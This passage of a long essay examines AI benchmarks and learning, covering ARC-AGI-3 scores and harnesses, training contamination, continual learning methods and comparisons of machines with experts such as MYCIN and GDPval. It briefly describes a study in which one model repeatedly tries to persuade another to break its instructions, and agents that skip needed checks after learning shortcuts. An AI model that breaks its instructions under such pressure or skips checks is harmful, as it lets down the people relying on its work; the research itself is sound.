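The Foundation's statement that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that some people solved each game, though in some cases eight out of ten may have failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but this one is plausible, because people who give up lose most of the marks and slow players lose a lot from the squaring in the scoring formula.

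### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%. Chollet said then that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, and the improvement came in less than six months.

| Model | Reported | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Standard |
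| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% | Provider's adapter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% | Not stated |

These scores are for the *semi-private* set of 55 games, except the last, whose set is also not stated. The Foundation does not publish the semi-private games, but it has to send them to the companies' computers to test their models.

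ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept notes in an algebraic shorthand it invented as it played. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded the next changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial, in which Astra could also write and run programs, it played a maze game called tu93. It began with a program for finding its way, added rules for fighting guards, then modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. Astra would have needed little of this if it had memorised solutions.

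With the provider's adapter, Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The comparison counts only moves that affect the game, so a machine can think for any length of time between them. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 in computation, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

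OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the model's score of 100%, but does not say which harness the model used. The score would be an improvement of 0.1 percentage points with the adapter, or 37 points on the standard harness. The larger improvement would settle most of the argument about memory.

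### Whose memory is it?

On the standard harness, the model saw a record of the game and any notes it had written in its visible replies. As OpenAI described it in July, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 40 screens. The model often had to work out the game again from its notes.

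The provider's adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. OpenAI had already tried both features on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The gap matters because many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, as though the model alone had improved that much. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". On this test, keeping track of what had already happened evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer about the next move.

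ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI ought to manage under those conditions. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on their notes. When comparing a machine with a person, it seems fair to let the machine remember too. This agrees with Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system that people will use.

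A harness can give a model too much help. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment. On another, the model scored zero with or without the harness, because the strategy the researchers had supplied didn't transfer. OpenAI's adapter gives the model only its own earlier work, with no strategy or information about the games.

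Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the adapter is proprietary and rival developers cannot use it, whereas TNW says that any developer can call its features. Both may be right, since a customer can switch the features on for OpenAI's models but a competitor cannot attach them to its own. That is a good reason to rank companies by the standard harness, but the 99.9% result is still relevant to what Astra can do in an unfamiliar game. It does not show whether anything Astra learns there lasts beyond the game.

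### Had the models practised?

ARC Prize now thinks models were prepared for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, tests that were supposed to be impossible to prepare for. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the puzzle grids as plain numbers, without mentioning colours or where the puzzles came from. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data included a great deal of ARC material.

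Chollet and colleagues call this problem *knowledge-dependent overfitting*. Ordinary overfitting means memorising particular examples, and keeping the test puzzles private prevents it. But a reasoning model can also adapt to problems that differ somewhat from its training examples, so training it on many similar puzzles may be enough. A developer could have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the working that succeeded, perhaps millions of times. The model would then have little left to work out during the test. Chollet and colleagues do not know whether any company did this on purpose or how much it raised the scores.

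ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder. Only 25 of its games are public, and the private ones use mostly different mechanics. But companies had more than five months between the benchmark's release and Astra's launch, and could have trained models on thousands of invented puzzle games in that time. Outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data, so they cannot rule this out. A score on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps fully private would remove the worry that the test games had leaked, but Astra could still have trained on similar ones.

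Even so, practice on other games alone would not teach a model the rules of a new one. If the private games are as different as ARC Prize intended, Astra's result counts strongly against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that trained models will fail on material absent from their training. Any hidden overlap between those games and Astra's training would have to be large to explain why it needed half as many moves as a typical person.

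### The amount of data

People seem to need much less practice than machines. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on as much language as a child hears, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. The model therefore learned from over 100,000 times as much language.

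The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which also learned dozens of languages, organic chemistry and tax law. Children also learn from sight and touch, but those born blind still learn to speak and reason, so vision cannot account for the whole difference.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known version of this criticism in November 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that this was obvious. He described asking a model to fix an error in a program. The model fixes it but introduces another, and when told about the new error, it apologises and brings back the old one. Yet the same model may do brilliantly in programming contests.

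Sutskever thought that models resemble a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes outstanding at it. In his comparison, a second student practises for only 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career, because whatever made her learn so quickly will help with other things.

One reply is that evolution gave people a head start. In Chollet's formula, this head start would count as prior knowledge, *P*, which would make human learning less efficient than it seems. Sutskever accepted this argument for seeing and moving, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years. He found it much less convincing for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved special abilities for them.

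Some small networks learn from far less data than language models do. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights, starts from random weights on every puzzle and sees nothing except that puzzle. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. A network with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC puzzles, solved about 76% of the public ones, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Training and answering took just over four hours on one chip.

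So machines can solve puzzles of this kind without training on most of the internet. But the designers built these networks around the puzzles, which amounts to supplying prior knowledge by hand. Cognizant's network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and another small network, described in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, scored 7%. Vakde considers learning from few examples the most important unsolved problem in AI.

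Astra's result doesn't directly answer Sutskever, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a machine makes in a game but not the trillions of words it was trained on. The result shows that a model can learn a new game from very little experience after training, but not that the training was efficient. If *E* in Chollet's formula included all of that training, Astra would probably score far below a child.

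A model's need for many training examples may not matter to someone who wants to use a finished model, because the developer has already trained it. It matters more where hardly any examples exist, as with a very rare disease. A physician who can learn from two cases then has an advantage, unless the model can learn the rest from context, as Astra did.

### Good at games, uneven elsewhere

If Astra had become generally better at unfamiliar problems, we would expect it to improve at most kinds of work, but the evidence is mixed. According to TNW, Astra's overall score was the same as its predecessor's in tests that the company Artificial Analysis ran at the launch. Astra invented fewer facts and did better on long assignments that required knowledge, but it did worse at customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

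GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar profile. TecStudio reports that it scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index of programming tasks, despite its perfect score on the games. Some users complained that it stopped during long tasks to ask odd questions, or repeated the same steps. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged that the model was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. These complaints are weak evidence of how often the model fails, but they are consistent with the index, and the repetition resembles the behaviour Sutskever described a year earlier.

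Chollet and colleagues explained this unevenness in January 2026 by arguing that reasoning models are reliable when their training covers the subject and something can check their answers. They claimed that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. But human experts also depend on what they know, as Chase and Simon's chess master did, so the difference is probably one of degree. A person who is good at a task can usually do a close variant of it, whereas the models that Kelly and colleagues tested sometimes got one version of an elementary question right and another wrong.

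Astra's success with new games also weakens the claim that models can reason only about subjects they know. It still fits the other condition, because a game shows when a level is complete. ARC Prize concedes that its games are simpler than the world. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, every game has a definite goal, and players have an Undo key. In medicine, patients respond differently to the same drug, and the right goal may be unclear, for instance when a treatment would prolong life but cause pain.

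The Foundation is preparing a harder test, ARC-AGI-4. It planned to release a new version every year up to the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), and by April 2026 it was hiring an engineer to lead work on the fourth. That version does not seem to have been released yet. In September ARC Prize said that it was looking for ways to test whether systems can improve themselves and whether they are capable of open-ended innovation, where nobody can write down the winning position in advance. It also said that Astra had made real progress in generalisation, but that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

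## Do today's systems learn from experience?

GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game while playing it, but unless its harness saves something, it will have to learn the game again next time. Learning from experience requires an improvement that lasts. Machines have been capable of this since the 1950s, at first mainly in checkers.

### From checkers to AlphaZero

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that 8 or 10 hours of play were enough for a computer to learn to play better than the person who had programmed it.

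His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum,

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* measured a feature of the position, such as how many more pieces the program had than its opponent, and each *w* represented that feature's importance. The program then worked backwards to find its best move, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program.

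The program's simplest way of learning was to store positions with their scores. Suppose it looked three moves ahead and found a position it had stored in an earlier game. The stored score came from looking three moves further, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It then stored the current position with this six-move score. If it found that position three moves ahead in another game, it would in effect be looking nine moves ahead.

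It also learned by playing against a copy of itself. The copy kept its coefficients (the *w*s) fixed during a game, while the learner adjusted its own after each move. Suppose the formula gave the current position a score of 2, but looking ahead gave it a score of 5. The second score was probably more accurate, because positions are easier to judge nearer the end of a game. So the program raised the coefficients of the features that had counted in its favour and lowered those of the features that had counted against it. If the learner won, the copy received the learner's coefficients for the next game.

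Samuel's program improved with practice, but he had to set its goal himself by fixing one scoring term, which counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, he wrote, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose.

Samuel also had to choose the list of features. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a neural network for backgammon, and after 1.5 million games against itself it played almost as well as the best human players. Experts adopted some of its opening moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. Its network estimated who would win from a given position and which moves were worth exploring, and a search used these estimates to look ahead. The training program adjusted the network's weights to bring the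 estimates closer to the results of the games and to the moves the search had selected. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after playing 44 million games of chess against itself. A person playing 16 games a day would need about 7,500 years to play that many.

Games suit this method unusually well. Samuel pointed out that they have a definite goal and definite rules, and that many problems of economic importance don't have such rules. A computer that knows the rules can also play both sides, so it can generate as much experience as it needs, and losing a game does no harm. Nobody can simulate patients well enough for a machine to learn by treating 44 million of them. Real patients get better or worse slowly and for many reasons, so their outcomes provide much poorer feedback than the result of a game.

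### Why deployed models stop learning

Language models also learn from experience when developers train them by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. But this training usually ends before release, and the model's weights then stay fixed.

One reason for not continuing to train a model is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new damages what a network could already do. If a hospital trains a model further on its radiology reports, the model can get worse at Spanish or become less likely to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a physician who studies radiology doesn't normally lose her Spanish. The training program calculates how to change each weight to improve the model's reports, and nothing in that calculation protects the other skills that depend on the same weights.

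*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that language models lose abilities when they are trained further. In one set of experiments, models with one to seven billion weights got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension as researchers trained them on more instructions, and the larger models in that range forgot more. In other experiments, further training weakened the effects of safety training. Some of the loss is less serious than it looks, because a model may still have the knowledge and only need a little retraining to use it.

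Researchers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, or by restricting changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. Reinforcement learning also seems to cause less forgetting than training on answers written by people, presumably because it strengthens things the model already sometimes does. But a network that resists change too strongly can't learn anything new. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which long training gradually makes a network less able to learn.

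Developers also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. They would have to test a model's safety again after each update. A company whose customers all share one model would not want a lesson from one customer's private files to change another customer's answers.

### Three ways to keep a lesson

Suppose a company uses an *agent*, a model that can take a series of actions through its harness, to answer questions about its sales database. The database records electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars, but nobody has told the agent. It reports that the average pair of headphones costs $4,999, and a check marks the answer wrong. There are three main ways to help it do better next time.

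The first is to keep past attempts in context. The harness saves a record of each attempt and its result, and puts it before the next question. The model can then correct its mistake by dividing by 100, immediately and without training. But the context has limited space, and the model has to process the whole record again for every new question, which costs money.

Another option is an external memory. After the attempt, the model writes a short note, such as "when the product is electronic, divide the price by 100", and the harness stores it in a file. The model searches this file for relevant notes when it gets a new question. The file can be much larger than the context, but the note may be wrong or too general, and the model may not look for it.

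Or the company can update the weights using reinforcement learning on the agent's attempts. To limit forgetting, it can leave the original weights unchanged and train its own small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*. The lesson then takes up no room in the context, and nobody has to put it into words. But training needs more computation and usually many more attempts.

The evidence on external memory is encouraging but comes partly from people who make such systems. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory system on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. An agent tried each task four times and could write a rule after each attempt to use later. The model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it when told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when also given the correct actions after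 each failure. With these corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

This was an easy test of learning, because the agent repeated the same tasks, and in the version with corrections it had already been given the answers. More interestingly, each model also did better when it read the other's notes. Human experts can also write notes for colleagues, but they usually find it hard to put their skill into words, as the neonatal nurses did.

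The most favourable result for weight updates comes from Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*. They gave a small model instructions to follow while a second model tried to persuade it to break them, changing its methods as the defence improved. Without any learning, the small model resisted 27.2% of the time. Putting past examples in its context didn't help (24.1%), but the best method of updating its weights raised the figure to 75.2%. The updated model also lost less of what it had learned earlier than the model that relied on context. Fallah and colleagues, too, were testing their own system, and they used only one kind of task.

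A model can forget even when its weights don't change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on one small model as it moved from using software tools to financial questions and then to biology. One method left the weights alone and repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions. It improved the model's results on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared once the method had rewritten the instructions for biology. Some of the methods that updated the weights kept more of their gains.

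### Continual Learning Bench

These studies used different tasks and models, so they are hard to compare. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) is an attempt at a standard measure of learning from experience. The benchmark covers software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, database questions, poker and sales forecasts. In each domain, a system works through a series of problems that share a hidden structure, which it can discover only by working on them.

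The database with prices in cents comes from this benchmark. A system gets 40 questions about the database. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and earns a higher reward for using fewer. The tables have unhelpful names such as "g2_reviews", so early questions take a lot of exploring, and a system that remembers what it found can answer later ones quickly. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and changes formats, so the system also has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

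Two or three experts in each domain reviewed the tasks. They checked that the work was realistic, that knowledge from earlier problems would help with later ones, and that a learner would improve measurably over the series.

A high reward alone would not show learning, because a strong model might do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The *gain* is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

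gain = (*r* − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

Here *r* is the average reward with experience, *r*₀ is the average without it, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest average possible. If experience raises a system's reward from 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1, it has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the gain is 0.25. A system that started at 0.80 would need to reach only 0.85 for the same gain.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, had a gain of 25.4%. No learner could reach 100% on most of these tasks, because nobody can know the quirks of a database before the first question, so this figure doesn't mean that the system learned a quarter as well as a person would. It still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

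Keeping a model's history in its context mostly worked better than using systems built specially for memory. One such system, ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% and cost about $63 for a full run. Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, with only its history in context, gained 16.4% for less than $8. But with GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 did as well as plain context, and Gemini 3.1 Pro learned slightly more with a notepad, although that difference was within the margin of error.

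Notes and summaries probably do worse because whoever writes them has to guess which details will matter later. Asawa and colleagues found that memory systems kept outdated beliefs and drew false generalisations from a few cases. Models with plain context had some of the same trouble, and often held on to an early mistake even after feedback showed it was wrong. In the disease studies, every system learned almost nothing. The experts had judged the pattern could be found, but coincidences in the data appear to have misled the models.

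Results varied a lot between the other domains. In sales forecasting, the best system had learned something useful by the third problem. In the radio task, it gradually mapped the transmitters, including ones that were silent at the time and that a system without memory would have missed.

Each series in the benchmark contains only tens of problems, so the whole history often fits in the model's context, whereas a year of work would not. The evaluation is also limited because Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates the model's weights.

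### Context and weights together

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, a November 2026 study by Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple, filled that second gap. It compared learning through context, through weight updates and through both, using 109 tasks in four settings. The agent had to fix faults in a software library, organise files through an app, measure temperatures in a simulated laboratory, or repair queries to a financial database. The researchers scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

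The method for updating weights was close to the one DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model, again with 16 attempts at a time. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the context-management method that did best overall.

| Setting | No learning | Weight updates only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Files | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
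| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context accounts for most of the improvement. Adding weight updates raised the average by only 2.2 percentage points, not much more than the uncertainty in the two figures, and lowered success on the file tasks. But the updates raised the average under all four ways of managing context that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried, by up to 6.3 points, so the benefit is probably real.

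They also tried the method that had worked so well for Fallah and colleagues, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it would give if it could see the feedback in advance. Used on its own, it scored 27.1%, slightly worse than no learning at all. So a method of updating weights that works well on one kind of task may not help with another.

Experience changed how the agents worked as well as how often they succeeded. Agents with past attempts in context spent less time looking things up, which was sensible when they already knew how an app worked, but they also began to skip checks they still needed. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally between the user and three roommates. In one attempt, an agent that only had past attempts in context asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished without checking. An agent that had also updated its weights worked out the right share,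 $29.75, and looked over its three requests before it finished. On that task, agents with context alone succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts, and agents with both context and updated weights succeeded in all 16.

Weight updates restored some checking in all four settings. A likely explanation is that the agent sees a shortcut that worked in past attempts, and training then penalises the shortcut when it fails. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes. Testing this would require forcing agents to check or preventing them from checking.

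The model in this study, Qwen3.5-9B, has about nine billion weights, and a larger one might make better use of its context or skip fewer checks. The use of 16 attempts is a more serious limit on how far the result applies to ordinary work. A program can reset a simulated laboratory and try again, but a physician can't give the same patient 16 different treatments and compare the results, and an employee who sends the wrong email can't take it back. For this reason, Fallah and colleagues designed their system to learn from a single attempt.

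### Can a model learn on the job?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI would soon learn mostly from its own experience. They thought human writing could teach machines only what people already know. They expected future agents to learn over months or years, in a continuous stream instead of separate conversations, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. A health agent, for instance, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep.

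The difficulty is choosing the reward. An agent that learned to lower people's heart rates might recommend sedatives, much as Samuel's program would have learned to lose if he had given it the wrong sign. Silver and Sutton suggested letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. This might well help, but it brings back some of the dependence on human judgment that they hoped to escape, and which games don't require.

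The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was less optimistic about how soon such learning would arrive. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called continual learning a "huge bottleneck". After spending probably over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast, he concluded that it was hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of language models. In his account, new employees are often not very useful at first, but become useful as they build up context, notice their own mistakes and find small improvements. He argued that a model, by contrast, may do a task reasonably well on the first day but no better six months later.

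Patel compared this with teaching the saxophone by written instructions. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends him away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play the piece. However good the notes become, students won't learn to play this way. The comparison is a good argument against relying on notes for skills that people can't put into words, but a weaker one against using them to pass on facts, such as that some prices are in cents.

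Patel (2025) sharpened his argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were paying other companies to build practice environments in which models could learn to use a web browser or Excel, but people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job by themselves, all this preparation was pointless, and if they would not, AGI was not imminent. This leaves out a third possibility, that models learn on the job a little and preparation covers much of the rest.

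One reply to Patel is that a model's weights may not need to change if its context is long enough to hold everything that has happened since its first day. The results above partly support this, since plain context was the best or nearly the best method in most of them. But if an employee reads, hears and writes 20,000 words in a working day, a context of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would be full in less than eight weeks. After that, something has to be left out or summarised, and the memory systems in Continual Learning Bench did this badly. A much longer context would postpone the problem, but models don't always act on a correction they have read.

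Another reply is that developers can simply retrain their models regularly on records of how people use them. A lesson from one workplace could then reach every copy of the model at once, which is a great advantage over human learning. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger thezvi makes the related point that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the job is done. By contrast, a company that trains an employee has to start again when she leaves.

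Regular retraining would probably work well for skills that many customers need, such as using a popular accounting program. It would do little for knowledge that is private or that goes out of date before the next version, such as the layout of one company's database. Retraining also has to replace outdated facts without disturbing other knowledge. Harrington and colleagues found that some of the methods that were best at preserving knowledge were poor at replacing outdated facts, a failure they call "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning replaced these facts more successfully but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

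These experiments refute Patel's claim if he means that models cannot learn on the job at all. One agent improved from 28.8% to 49.4% by reading its earlier attempts, and the improvement lasts as long as the harness keeps the record. His narrower claim, that models don't learn as employees do, still looks right for the systems tested, because none has been shown to keep improving over months of varied work. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, since Continual Learning Bench tested models from the spring and Apple's model was small.

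Meinert and colleagues set a much higher standard. They list ten properties they would like to see in a single agent, including learning from consequences that arrive after a long delay, knowing when to gather more information, and working without resets that undo its mistakes. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten. They acknowledge that the list is a matter of opinion, and they don't claim that an agent needs all ten properties to count as a continual learner. But most people in skilled jobs have to work without resets and may wait months to find out whether a decision was right.

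## How do machines compare with experts at the experts' own work?

The most direct way to compare a machine with an expert is to give both the same work and have someone judge the results. Psychologists were doing this before the field of AI had a name, though their "machines" were formulas that a clerk could work out by hand.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of predicting what a person will do. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the *clinical* method as human judgment based on informal contemplation, sometimes after discussion with colleagues. The *mechanical* method is a formal procedure, such as an equation.

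Both methods start from the same facts but combine them differently. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will return within a year. A clinician reads the file and forms an impression. A mechanical rule might give two points for each previous admission and one for living alone, and predict a return for anyone with five points or more. Anyone who applies the rule to a patient who lives alone and has two previous admissions will get five points and predict a return, whereas a clinician might judge the same file differently on different days.

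Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with a formula's, on subjects such as students' grades and whether parolees would offend again. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals. Kahneman and Klein cited a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, which found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average.

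Formulas, if they count as machines, matched experts at some narrow judgments about seventy years ago. But the formulas only combined information, and a person still had to interview the patient and decide what belonged in the file. People seem to be good at collecting information and less good at combining it.

### MYCIN

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford University built MYCIN, an early expert system that recommended drugs for serious infections. It had several hundred rules. One said, roughly, that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and fails to hold a standard laboratory stain, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. If one rule supported a conclusion with strength *x* and another supported it with strength *y*, MYCIN combined them as

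*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

Two rules of strength 0.6 and 0.5 therefore gave a combined 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule removed half of the 0.4 of doubt that the first had left.

Like the Logic Theorist, MYCIN worked backwards. To decide whether a patient might have *Bacteroides*, it searched for rules with that conclusion, then for the facts those rules needed. If no other rule could supply a fact, it prompted the physician for it. On request, it could show the rules it had used to reach its advice.

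In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know how the program worked chose the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

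| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
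| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, which could easily be luck, but it was clearly no worse than the specialists as a group. Even its score looks low because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, most judges agreed with MYCIN that the patient needed drugs for tuberculosis, but two marked the same prescription unacceptable.

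Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. The written summaries also helped MYCIN a good deal. In one case, a physician had already noticed and recorded an important clue, a purple rash, which MYCIN could ask about but couldn't see.

Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. It faced practical problems that were separate from the quality of its advice. Yu and colleagues had left open whether physicians would accept it, what it would cost and what legal issues it would raise. The program had no connection to hospital records, so a physician had to type in the answers to its questions, which could take half an hour. Experts also had to keep revising its rules as new drugs and side effects appeared.

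### Professional tasks with full instructions

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same design on a far larger scale. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to combine two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with the human's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

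On GDPval, the best model in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against experts 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The table of results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, doesn't include GDPval.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, split the 74% that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored on this measure into 60% wins and 14% ties. With the same share of ties, a second expert exactly as good as the first would win half of the other 86% and score 43 + 14 = 57%. So the models passed parity with experts on these tasks some time ago, at least in the judges' opinion.

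That opinion is less reliable than it sounds. Two judges agreed only 71% of the time, and the comparisons weren't perfectly blind because the model Grok's output sometimes included its name. OpenAI also designed the test that it uses to report its own models' success.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what a win rate is worth in time. Suppose a professional has a model try the task, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

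*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do the work (*M*), and checking it took 109 minutes (*R*). The professional would need 404 minutes alone (*H*), and the chance that the model's work was good enough (*w*) was 0.39. The expected total is therefore 360 minutes, only 11% less than the professional would need alone, although the model itself was 90 times faster. If *w* rose to 0.849 and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 175 minutes, most of it spent on checking.

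### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements and product designs, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

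When the index came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of its projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the index but had scored 84.9% on GDPval. Both figures are the share of its work that people judged at least as good as a professional's.

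Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

In one respect the index is a harder test for machines than GDPval, because the freelancer's own work sets the standard and the human score is therefore 100% by definition. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably fall short on some projects too, but Mazeika and colleagues didn't test one. Evaluators also had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser, so the projects lean towards visual work, where models are relatively weak, and exclude most back-end programming, where they are strong. On the other hand, the index leaves out any project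 that requires talking to the client.

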